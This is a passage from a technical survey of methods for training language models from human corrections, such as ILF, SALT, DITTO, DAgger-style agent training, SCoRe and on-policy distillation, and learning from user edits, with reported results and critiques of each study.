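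Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the refinements were easier for GPT-3 to imitate than the annotators' summaries. GPT-3 gave the refinements higher probabilities even before training, and fitted them more closely after it. Good examples that a model can imitate may therefore be more useful than better ones that it can't. This would favour corrections in general, since an edited draft usually stays close to something a model would write. The explanation fits less well with the finding that ILF changed GPT-3 more, as measured by KL divergence, than training on the annotators' summaries did. Scheurer and colleagues had expected ILF to change it less.

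The human comments explain only part of the refinements' quality. When FeedME revised its drafts without a comment, evaluators preferred the revision to the draft 59.4% of the time. Including the comment raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five refinements raised it to 69.1%. FeedME fixed the annotator's main complaint in 30.8% of cases without the comment and in only 49.6% with it.

The selection step wasn't very reliable either. Evaluators preferred the refinement it chose to one picked at random 56% of the time. Choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65%. Longer summaries may have been more complete, but a human preference for length could have affected this result too.

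Scheurer and colleagues also trained a reward model on the annotators' comparisons. They had FeedME write 64 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest, rather than using the reward model for reinforcement learning. This method beat every model in the experiment that was only fine-tuned, including the ILF model, but it takes a lot of compute because the model has to write 64 summaries for each request. The best result, 50.8%, came from applying the reward model to 64 summaries from the ILF model, although that figure comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries. The models therefore seem to have learned partly different things from the comments and the comparisons.

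### Repairing programs

Code suits ILF better than summaries do, because software can test whether a refinement works. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), people commented on faulty Python programs and a model used the comments to repair them. Unit tests, which check a program's output automatically, determined which repairs were used for training. A repair based on a misreading of the comment could therefore become a training target only if it passed the tests anyway.

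On a benchmark of basic programming problems, the share that the model solved at its first attempt rose by 10 percentage points. Training on the refinements also worked better than training on the benchmark's own correct programs or on repairs written by people. As with the summaries, a likely explanation is that models learn more easily from model-written text. The refinements are unlikely to have helped more by being better answers, because all three sets of programs were meant to be correct.

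The model that wrote the repairs used feedback successfully about three times as often after fine-tuning on examples of repair as it did with a single example in its prompt. The quality of the comments mattered too. People identified more bugs than InstructGPT, which often wrote irrelevant comments, such as "Great job!", about programs that didn't work. InstructGPT could still repair some of the programs it had failed to criticise correctly.

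### Learning to correct, or learning the corrected text

ILF discards the draft and the comment before it trains the learner. In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is wasteful. Annotators at Amazon took 1,000 prompts, each with one response. People had written about a quarter of the responses, and three fairly weak models had generated the rest. The annotators listed each response's good and bad points, then revised it, making only the changes needed to address their critique. A second annotator reviewed every example.

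Jin and colleagues built three training sets from the same annotations. The first contained only the prompt and the revised response, so training on it is SFT on corrected text. The second placed the original response before the revision. The third included the original response, the critique and the revision, so a model trained on it learns to write a draft, criticise it and then improve it.

Crowdworkers compared the models' final responses to 486 new prompts, with five people judging each pair. They preferred the model trained on the full sequence to the one trained only on revisions 64% of the time. A model trained on the original response and the revision, without the critique, beat the revisions-only model 58.5% of the time. In a direct comparison, the full-sequence model beat the one trained without critiques only 54% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from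 learning to revise a draft.

Training on the original response also teaches the model to write that response, including its faults. This would be harmful in an ordinary chat assistant, but here the user only needs to see the final revision. The full-sequence model also writes much more text, and this extra computation may explain some of its advantage. Testing this would require giving the revisions-only model the same amount of computation, for example by letting it write several answers and choose one.

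Jin and colleagues also used their best model to revise ChatGPT's responses. The revised version won 56.6% of the time after one revision and 65.9% after five. GPT-4 was the only judge, on just 80 test prompts. Its judgments can differ noticeably from people's. In the comparison where crowdworkers' judgments gave a win rate of 58.5%, GPT-4's gave 68.8%.

### Using the words that an editor removes

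SFT on an edited text ignores the draft, although the words a person deleted are evidence of what the model does wrong. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) used these deleted words in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*. At the medical software company Abridge, models drafted clinical notes from recorded doctor-patient conversations, and doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work. The training data consisted of 1,279 edited passages from seven doctors' notes.

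On average, the edits changed only about 6% of the tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on the edited notes therefore mostly trains the model to repeat its own words, and the few words the doctor changed have little effect on the loss.

Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training, or SALT, deals with the two groups of words separately. An algorithm lines up the draft with the edited version to find which tokens the person kept, removed or added. SALT makes the kept and added tokens more likely, using the same loss as SFT. For each removed token, it uses

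loss = − log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives the token. If the model gives the wrong "4" in Mr Dunn's email a probability of 0.99, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. If it gives the token a probability of 0.01, it adds only 0.01. The trainers can also give each group a different weight, for example to make the model pay more attention to what the editor added.

Yao and colleagues measured the results mainly with ROUGE-1, a score for how many words a summary shares with a reference text. They used one set of passages edited by the software's users and one from the older dataset they had originally trained the model on.

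| Training on the edits | ROUGE-1, edited notes | ROUGE-1, older notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | 36.1 |
| SFT on the edited text | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 34.8 |
| SFT, with some of the older data mixed in | 59.6 | 35.6 |
| SALT on the edits and on the older data | 60.4 | 36.3 |

SFT on the edits made the model worse at its original task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. SALT reduced this a little, but mixing in older data helped more on both sets. In the last row, Yao and colleagues treated the original human-written notes as if they were edits of the model's drafts, which provided deleted words without new annotation. Penalising deleted words seems to produce a real but modest gain, though word overlap only roughly measures whether a clinical note is correct.

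They also compared SALT with DPO on GPT-2 (117 million parameters), using the edited note as the preferred text and the draft as the rejected one. SALT scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.381 for plain SFT and 0.379 for the better of two DPO settings. SALT also scored highest on METEOR, a related measure, with 0.320, but there DPO (0.301) beat SFT (0.292).

Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO did poorly because it penalises the whole draft, including the words the doctor kept. This can't be the complete explanation, because the effects of words that appear in both versions largely cancel in the DPO loss, as they do in CoRLL. DPO may also have learned little. On new examples, by the paper's measure, it favoured the edited note over the draft only 48% or 53% of the time, depending on the setting, which is close to chance. SALT did so 59% of the time. The comparison is some evidence for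 SALT on very small models, but little evidence of how DPO would perform with a larger model and more edits.

Human evaluation was limited to 25 passages from the older dataset, for which two medical students ranked summaries. Privacy concerns ruled out human evaluation on the edited notes. Yao and colleagues point out that an edit may correct a mistake or merely reflect the doctor's taste. The loss on a deleted word is the same in both cases, though the developer would presumably want to teach corrections to everyone's model and personal preferences only to that doctor's.

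### Making comparisons from a few demonstrations

The main experiments so far used hundreds or thousands of annotations. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, tried to teach a model one person's style from fewer than ten. Their method, DITTO, assumes that the person's own text is better than anything the model writes for the same prompt. This assumption turns a few demonstrations into as many comparisons as the trainers want:

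1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write several responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Form pairs of texts. In 70% of them, the demonstration beats a response from the current model. In 20%, it beats a response from an earlier version. In the remaining 10%, a later version's response beats an earlier one's.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, keeping the model from step 1 as the reference.
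5. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

In a user study, sixteen people each chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two emails for each of two of them. They could start from a draft by GPT-4, and they typically changed nearly half of it. Many of the demonstrations were therefore corrections of GPT-4's writing, rather than of writing by the learner, a much smaller model, Mistral 7B. The participants then judged emails that the various systems wrote for the other two tasks.

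DITTO's emails won 72.1% of their comparisons with the other systems' emails, and those from SFT on the same demonstrations won 60.1%. GPT-4's emails won 48.1% when its prompt included the demonstrations, 44.2% when participants wrote and refined the prompt themselves, and 25% when the prompt contained only the task. The study's 320 judgements were spread over ten possible pairings of systems, so only about 32 compared DITTO directly with SFT.

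A larger test used seven texts from each of 20 authors, and GPT-4 judged which output sounded more like the author. On emails and blog posts, DITTO won 71.7% of its comparisons and SFT won 56.8%. On news articles, DITTO won 82.5% and SFT won 73.9%.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested variants of DITTO. When the model wrote all its responses at the start, instead of writing new ones as it improved, the win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. The demonstrations were the same in both cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that on-policy data helped. The result is consistent with the proof that a version of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT on average, because that proof covers a linear loss and DITTO uses DPO's. Updating the reference model each round, as SPIN does, reduced the win rate to 45.8%, perhaps because the model then overfitted to the few demonstrations.

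They then compared demonstrations with preference labels. One of the paper's authors wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of the model's responses. Training on all 500 pairs did no better than DITTO with the four demonstrations. The model's responses were all unlike the author's writing, so choosing the better of two couldn't teach it her style. Labels worked better when the responses came from a model already trained on the demonstrations, but 500 pairs still didn't match DITTO. This agrees with the theoretical point that comparisons mostly redistribute probability among things a model can already write. However, the test had only one annotator, and its goal of matching her own style suits demonstrations unusually well.

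DITTO assumes that a person's demonstrations are always better than the model's outputs, which is plausible when the person who wrote the demonstrations is also the judge. It would have been false for the summaries of Reddit posts, where labellers preferred the RLHF models' summaries to the posters' more than 60% of the time. DITTO can also damage a model's other abilities. Some models trained on a person's writing refused to write code.

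### Edits in larger training pipelines

Developers can combine corrections with preference comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and could then improve it by editing it directly or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen, and rejected. Meta used this preference data to train its reward model and to fine-tune the policy with DPO.

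Asking annotators to compare two responses and then edit one makes sense because they have already done the reading that the edit requires. How much the edits contributed to Llama 3 can't be determined from its overall performance, because so much else went into the model.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human feedback and edits to train two additional models, one to give feedback and one to make edits. Annotators wrote comments on model responses and edited responses to follow such comments. When a user asks something, an ordinary model drafts a response, the feedback model criticises it and the edit model rewrites it. With several drafts, critiques and edits for each question, a system built on 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as the judge. DeepSeek R1 scored 92.3 at the time.

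The method resembles Jin and colleagues' full sequence but uses a separate model for each step. The model that writes the first draft doesn't learn from the corrections, so it can keep making the same mistakes, and the system has to repair them every time.

### What the labels cost

These results would be much easier to compare if the time for each kind of label had been reported, but the published figures are mostly totals. For the Reddit summaries, 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took at least about two minutes. That may seem long for choosing between two short texts, but the labellers also had to read the post, and before that they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone.

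Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on annotation and human evaluation. If all of it had gone on the 5,000 training examples, each example, with its comparison, comment and ideal summary, would have cost $8. The real figure must be lower, since the $40,000 also covered other examples and the evaluations. Because one person did all three tasks for each post, we can't tell from the total what any of them would cost alone. Someone who only wrote the summary, for instance, wouldn't need to read three drafts first.

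For a single user's style, the gap between the number of demonstrations and the number of comparisons may be large enough that exact times don't matter. At one minute each, the 500 comparisons in Shaikh and colleagues' test would take more than eight hours. The four demonstrations would take longer only if each email took over two hours to write.

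## Experiments with DAgger-style training of language-model agents

In most experiments that apply DAgger to language models, the expert is a stronger model rather than a person. A coding agent can take dozens of turns on a task, and a model can propose a better action at each turn far more cheaply than a programmer can. These experiments can test whether it helps to train on situations the learner itself reaches, but they don't measure the quality or cost of human corrections.

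### An expert action at every turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to fix bugs in real software projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem. It searches and edits files, runs commands and submits a patch, which succeeds if it passes the project's tests. The expert was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in coding.

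An action here is a whole turn, meaning some reasoning and a tool call. Each round works as follows:

1. At every turn, the expert reads the history so far and proposes an action, which the software records.
2. A weighted coin toss decides whether the agent carries out the expert's action or one from the learner.
3. The result of the action joins the history, and the next turn begins.
4. When the run ends, the trainers discard it if the agent submitted no valid patch.
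5. The learner trains by SFT to produce the expert's action at every turn, including the turns it took itself.

Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each. The expert took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the other three. The learner therefore took only about 28% of the turns, although in use it has to take them all. The theory behind DAgger requires the expert's average share to approach zero. Each round also seems to have used only the newest data, whereas DAgger aggregates data from all rounds. DAgger's guarantee therefore doesn't cover this method, and whether it works can only be shown by experiment.

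In a second version, the learner takes up to the first 40 turns and the expert finishes the task. Li and colleagues call this AggreVaTe-style, but it borrows only the handover from AggreVaTe. The learner still copies the expert's actions and doesn't learn how each action affects the outcome.

They compared both versions with SFT on the expert's own runs, with reinforcement learning and with on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes its own text and the expert's probabilities serve as feedback on each token. All of these methods raise or lower the log probability of some action in some situation, multiplied by a weight:

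| Method | Who reaches the situation | Whose action training uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Expert | Expert's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner's | How much better than expected the result was |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner's | log (expert's probability ÷ learner's probability) |
| DAgger-style | Both, in turns | Expert's | 1 |

Suppose the learner gives "4 May" a probability of 0.5 in Mr Dunn's email and writes it, but the expert would have given it 0.01. On-policy distillation multiplies the update by log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9, which makes the wrong date much less likely. Reinforcement learning also makes the date less likely if the email fails, but it lowers the probability of everything else in the email too. Both methods only score what the learner wrote, while DAgger gives it the right date to imitate.

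The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub. Li and colleagues used the 466 that would run on their system.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

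Before training, the 4B model submitted a patch for only 52% of the tasks. SFT raised this to 98%, and much of its benefit may have come from teaching the model to submit a patch at all. The DAgger-style model submitted patches about as often as the SFT model, so its further improvement came from better patches.

### How much of the gain comes from DAgger

The DAgger-style models beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or 18 and 17 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the paper gives no error bars, so luck may explain part of either lead. On 100 tasks held out from the training collection, the 4B model led by one task and the 8B model by three. The 8B model's 6.4-point lead over SFT is more convincing, and the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes.

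SFT also had less data. The expert attempted all 2,338 training tasks once, and the trainers kept its 684 successful runs. The DAgger-style training collected up to 2,560 runs and kept unsuccessful ones if they ended in a valid patch. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing the methods on equal numbers of training samples. On 100 of the SWE-bench tasks, the 4B DAgger-style model reached 26%, while SFT peaked at 20% before falling to 19%. The paper does not include a cleaner test, which would repeat all five rounds with the expert taking every turn, so that the methods differed only in whose actions led to the situations in the training data.

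A separate measurement supports the explanation that SFT suffers from covariate shift. Li and colleagues let each 4B learner attempt 100 tasks alone and used the reverse KL divergence to measure how far its token probabilities were from the expert's. For SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. For both mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10. The SFT learner was moving away from the expert in situations it reached on its own, even as it trained on more of the expert's data. However, ordinary overfitting could produce the same rise, and ruling it out would require checking that the divergence didn't also rise on new runs by the expert.

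The poor result for reinforcement learning shows very little about reinforcement learning in general. GRPO has the learner attempt each task several times, here eight, and rewards attempts that do better than the group's average. If all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from. The untrained 4B model solved 5% of the held-out tasks, and at that rate all eight attempts fail 66% of the time. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues used a published set of 293 moderately difficult tasks, but GRPO then had only an eighth as many tasks as the other methods. GRPO also had no help from the expert, whereas developers often start reinforcement learning from a model already trained to copy demonstrations. The reward came from software tests, so the result is not evidence about reward models trained on human comparisons.

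In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Both flaws make absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less for comparing methods that start from the same model and use the same tests.

### Letting the expert finish the task

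In DAgger, the actions that the expert proposes on the learner's turns are never carried out, so there is no way to see whether they would have worked. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, solve this by having the expert take over at a random turn, up to turn 30, and complete the task. They keep only the runs that pass the software tests, and train the learner only on the expert's turns, with its own earlier turns as context. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then took over, found the bug, fixed it and tested the fix.

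The larger learner had 32 billion parameters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the expert. The learner and the comparison models had already been trained to imitate expert runs.

| Further training of the 32B model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |

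Training on a mixture of expert runs and takeovers worked better than training on expert runs alone, and it used about a third less data. In early experiments, the mixture also did better than takeovers alone, perhaps because the learner still needs examples of how to start a task well.

Training the 32B model on its own turns made it worse, even when the runs succeeded. When Lauffer and colleagues included those turns in the loss, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to its starting score. Training on runs that the model had completed successfully by itself also made it much worse. A run can pass the tests despite containing many bad steps, and SFT trains the model to imitate all of them. For instance, some agents read the same file repeatedly before fixing the bug. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files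 at least 20 times in a row. This filter removed only 45 of the 32B model's runs, but without it the model's score was 3.6 points lower. Repetitive runs also hurt the 7B model, but training on its own turns did not.

They also measured covariate shift directly by converting each run's history into a vector and comparing the learner's distribution with the expert's. The gap widened sharply between about turns 10 and 30, then more slowly, even though the learners had already been trained to imitate this expert. If this gap hurts performance, late takeovers should help more than early ones. The score was 31.0% with takeovers by turn 6 and 32.6% with takeovers between turns 16 and 30. This difference is in the predicted direction but is only eight tasks.

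Lauffer and colleagues also retested a published 32B model and got a score of 36.4%, compared with the 40.2% its developers had reported. Differences in test setup can therefore change scores by as much as DAgger's lead in Li and colleagues' experiment, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, letting the expert finish the task did worse than mixing turn by turn, by 2.8 points for the 4B model and 2.5 for the 8B model. But this version didn't select runs that passed the tests, and selecting them was a main reason for letting the expert finish.

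### Correcting only the first mistake

Labelling every turn assumes that the expert can tell immediately which action is best. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption suits robots better than language agents. For example, a web search can look sensible at first but turn out three turns later to be useless. They also object that DAgger relies completely on the expert, although an expert model makes mistakes too.

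In their method, SCoRe, the expert waits until the learner has finished:

1. The learner attempts the whole task.
2. If its answer is wrong, the expert reads the full run, together with the correct answer, and looks for the earliest mistake.
3. The expert replaces that one step, and the learner continues from there.
4. If the learner fails again, the expert corrects the next mistake, up to a limit of five attempts.
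5. If the learner reaches the correct answer, the corrected run becomes training data.

In one geometry problem, the learner mixed up which two angles of an isosceles triangle were equal. The expert corrected that step, and the learner solved the rest by itself. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction, so the training data stay close to what the learner can already do.

The final check catches corrections that lead to the wrong answer, but not ones that are wrong for other reasons. For example, one question asked which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" had earned. The learner named an Ivor Novello Award, which members of Deep Purple had won. The stored answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, so the expert called the learner's answer a mistake and steered it to the Hall of Fame. The run passed the check, so the learner would have trained on a correction of an arguably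 correct answer.

Lyu and colleagues also prove that the learner's errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. The proof assumes that the learner rarely disagrees with the expert in its own situations, but that is what the training is supposed to achieve. The experiments are better evidence. A 7-billion-parameter learner, with a 72-billion-parameter expert, got these average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics and fact-finding:

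| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copying complete expert runs | 43.0 |
| SFT on corrected runs | 46.1 |
| Copying complete expert runs, then GRPO | 48.2 |
| SFT on corrected runs, then SCoRe's reinforcement learning | 52.3 |
| The expert, without further training | 51.1 |

Training on corrections scored about 3 points higher than plain copying with the same number of training tasks, and reinforcement learning added 6 more. In SCoRe's reinforcement learning stage, the learner starts just before its original mistake. It gets a large reward for the right final answer. Otherwise it gets 0.5 for repeating the expert's correction, or 0.1 for a well-formed step that avoids the original mistake. A version that started from the beginning of each task scored 48.4, so most of the benefit of this stage seems to depend on practising from just before the mistake.

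Each correction also yields a comparison between the expert's step and the learner's. On four of the benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues trained the SFT model on these comparisons with DPO and found only marginal gains, while reinforcement learning on the same data helped much more. They suggest that DPO needs several alternatives for each situation, and here it had only two.

GRPO did much better here than in Li and colleagues' experiment, presumably because the learner had copied expert runs first. It still gave no improvement on four harder web-search benchmarks, where copying alone averaged 22.8, adding GRPO gave 22.2, and SCoRe reached 30.5. Lyu and colleagues didn't test DAgger itself, so their objection to it is untested. Li and colleagues' results show that labelling every turn can work for software, where the agent sees the relevant code before it edits anything.

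### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation gets more information from the expert than DAgger does, because the expert's probabilities provide feedback on every token. A 150-token email gets 150 pieces of feedback, while reinforcement learning typically gives it a single score. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) justifies the method as a remedy for covariate shift, which is also the justification for DAgger.

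The expert can be the same size as the learner. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) trained two copies of one model to solve school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on the problems, which brought its accuracy to 20.5%, and used it as the expert for the other, which started at 14.4%. The learner ended up more accurate than its expert, and it did best when it trained entirely on text it had written itself.

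Large developers have adopted the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, each giving feedback on the learner's own text. It also cites a report by Qwen3's developers that distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. The GPU-hour figure excludes training the teachers.

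A weak learner may gain little from on-policy distillation at first, because it soon reaches situations where it can't complete the task even with good advice. After 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' 4B model scored 13% on the 100-task subset with on-policy distillation and 20% with DAgger-style mixing, in which the expert keeps the early runs on track. In Lyu and colleagues' web-search tests, on-policy distillation averaged 24.2, slightly better than copying but worse than SFT on corrected runs (25.4). They suspect the expert's behaviour was too far beyond the learner's ability, and note that more data and computing might have reduced the problem.

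The method also needs the expert's token probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that this rules out closed models whose developers don't release these probabilities. It also rules out people. An annotator could in principle supply labels for DAgger, such as by telling the learner to write "14 May", but she can't report that she would have written "14" with probability 0.93 and "the" with probability 0.04.

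### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

SFT can make a model worse at things it could already do, as Yao and colleagues found when they trained a model on edited clinical notes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that online reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting. This is probably because SFT moves the model towards all of the expert's habits, including those that don't matter for the task. If the annotator opens every email with "Good morning", SFT teaches the model that greeting along with the correct dates. Reinforcement learning starts from emails the model already writes, so a reward for correct dates doesn't train it to change its greeting.

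Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only demonstrations. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and others use the model as its own expert by showing it demonstrations. The learner sees only the prompt and writes a response. A second copy of the model sees the prompt and a demonstration, and gives probabilities for each token of the learner's response. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the second copy's.

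Suppose the annotator's demonstration email begins "I am sorry for the wait", but the learner begins with "We". Scheduled sampling would train the learner to continue with "am". The copy that has seen the demonstration predicts the next word from both the demonstration and the learner's "We", so it gives "are" a high probability. It can respond to the learner's situation as DAgger's expert does, without further work by the annotator.

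In one experiment, a single model learned three skills in sequence this way without losing the earlier skills or its unrelated prior abilities. This suggests that some of the forgetting under supervised fine-tuning comes from training on text the model did not write, rather than from the demonstrations themselves.

The method is limited by how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. If the model can't work out why the annotator apologised, the copy given her email won't provide useful feedback about apologies. *iSDFT* (2026) criticises another assumption, that the copy's probabilities are the correct target at every token. For example, a copy given an email to Mr Dunn might assign "Dunn" too high a probability in an email to someone else, and the learner would copy this error. *iSDFT* instead allows targets that use only part of the information in the demonstration, although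 this makes the learner slower to learn from a good one.

An annotator's corrected email could replace the demonstration, and researchers have also tried giving the second copy of the model a user's reply. With either approach, a person could write one correction and the model would work out what it implies for each token.

### When the expert is a person

Labelling every turn by hand would be very expensive. Li and colleagues collected 2,560 runs. If each had 30 turns and a programmer needed one minute per turn, the labels would take 1,280 hours. She would probably need longer, since she would have to understand everything the agent had done so far. If the learner were also meant to copy the reasoning behind each action, she would have to write that too. Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts as a possible extension of their method but didn't test it.

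Robotics researchers met the problem earlier and found that cost wasn't the only difficulty. In the original DAgger, the person shows how she would steer while the learner drives. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes her steering worse, because people steer by feeling how the car responds. If the car doesn't respond, or responds only some of the time because control keeps switching between her and the learner, she may think the steering is slow and overcorrect. The learner then copies the overcorrections. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly on memory, so they may give different labels for the same situation.

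HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person decide when to take over:

1. The learner first copies ordinary demonstrations.
2. It then drives while the person watches.
3. When she thinks the car is in danger, she takes the wheel and keeps full control until the car is safe again.
4. Only her actions during these recoveries join the training data.
5. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the process repeats.

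Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars. All the learners began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving, then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger and plain copying. DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect the person's labels got worse in those rounds, but they didn't measure label quality separately.

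Kelly and colleagues also tested the methods in a real car, with the parked cars simulated. Over roughly a kilometre of driving, the copying policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. They warn that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing.

HG-DAgger can also estimate when the learner needs help. The learner consists of several networks trained on the same data, and its uncertainty is measured by how much they disagree. Kelly and colleagues recorded this uncertainty each time the person took over and used the average from the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. In simulations, the final policy collided 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started in situations below it. A similar threshold could be used to alert a person when a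 language agent needs help, so that no one would have to watch every run.

The argument about steering doesn't apply directly to text, because an agent can wait while a programmer reads, and she doesn't need to feel how the code responds. But Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger quickly, and an agent's mistake may look harmless for many turns. By the time the programmer takes over, she may be able to show the agent how to repair the damage but not how to avoid it.

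### Learning from takeovers by imperfect experts

HG-DAgger still copies what the person does, so it depends on her skill. RLIF instead penalises the learner for the action that led to the takeover. To compare the two, Luo and colleagues simulated experts of different quality. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a given position. The scores below use a scale on which 100 is a reference expert's performance:

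| Expert's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88.5 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| About 40 | 80.9 | 60.0 | 35.7 |
| About 10 | 64.0 | 28.5 | 8.9 |

Plain copying scored 54.1, so bad corrections seem to have been worse than no corrections. RLIF did far better than the weaker experts. On a simulated hopping robot, it scored about 108 with an expert that scored 15.

These results depend on when the simulated experts took over. Even the worst expert judged the learner's actions by a separate standard, so RLIF could use good judgements even when the expert's own actions were bad, while HG-DAgger and DAgger relied mainly on the actions. When takeovers happened at random, RLIF's score on the pen task fell to 42.9 with the best expert and 28.3 with the worst. RLIF also wasn't always ahead when the expert was good. On a simulated walking robot, HG-DAgger with the best expert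 intervening at random 85% of the time scored 112.7, compared with 109.0 for RLIF.

Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded every time at pushing a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. A person's decisions about when to take over can therefore be good enough for RLIF, at least on short tasks where an observer can see the problem at once.

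For a language agent, the action just before a takeover is often the wrong one to penalise. If a programmer stops the agent at turn 40 because it has been editing the wrong file since turn 12, RLIF penalises turn 39. Reinforcement learning can in principle trace the penalty back to turn 12, but that takes many runs. In SCoRe, the expert finds the earlier turn by reading the whole run afterwards. A programmer who did the same would need to write only one corrected turn, but would have to read all 40 first.

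## Studies of users' edits and replies

People who use a writing assistant already read and fix its drafts before sending them under their own names, so developers can collect corrections without paying annotators. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* argues that these corrections should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. But developers can't choose which drafts users correct, how thoroughly they correct them, or whether they respond at all.

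### One edit, three signals

In the earlier example of Mr Dunn's email, the assistant drafts "Mr Dunn, your part will arrive on 4 May. Please note that repeated enquiries slow us down." The user changes this to "Mr Dunn, your part will arrive on 14 May. I am sorry for the wait." A developer can learn from this edit in three ways.

SFT trains the model to copy the edited email, which makes all 15 of its words more likely, both the 8 that come from the draft and the 7 that are new.

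The edit also serves as a comparison, because the user preferred her version to the draft. DPO makes the 7 words she added more likely and the 9 words she removed less likely. The terms for the 8 words that both versions share largely cancel, as in CoRLL.

Finally, developers can measure the size of the edit, usually by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in whole words, the new date takes 1 substitution and the new second sentence takes 6 substitutions and 2 deletions, for a total of 9. Dividing this by the draft's 17 words gives 0.53. A developer can train a model to predict this ratio for new drafts, then use reinforcement learning to produce drafts that need less editing.

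The cost reflects how much the user typed, not how much each change mattered. It is 1 for correcting the date and 8 for replacing the rude sentence, although Mr Dunn may care more about the date. It also doesn't show what the draft should have said.

Whether an unedited draft counts as approval depends on which signal the developer uses. SFT trains the model to repeat the draft as a good answer. DPO does not change the model, because the two texts in the pair are identical. If the signal is the amount of editing, the draft gets a 0, the best possible score.

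### The balance equation

Coactive learning assumes only that edits tend to improve the draft. *Principled Fine-tuning* makes a stronger assumption, which connects edits to the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, let q(B | A) be the probability that a user who receives draft A turns it into B, and let c(A) be the average cost of editing A. The target policy π* minimises the average edit cost plus a KL penalty of strength β. Its formula is the one for the best policy in RLHF, with the cost as a negative reward:

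π*(A) = π_ref(A) exp(−c(A)/β) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The balance equation is

q(B | A) / q(A | B) = π*(B) / π*(A)

If the target policy writes B four times as often as A, a user who receives A must be four times as likely to change it into B as a user who receives B is to change it into A.

Now take a pair of texts, A and B, from the logs. Either the model wrote A and the user changed it to B, or the model wrote B and the user changed it to A. The probability that B is the edited version, and so the preferred one, is

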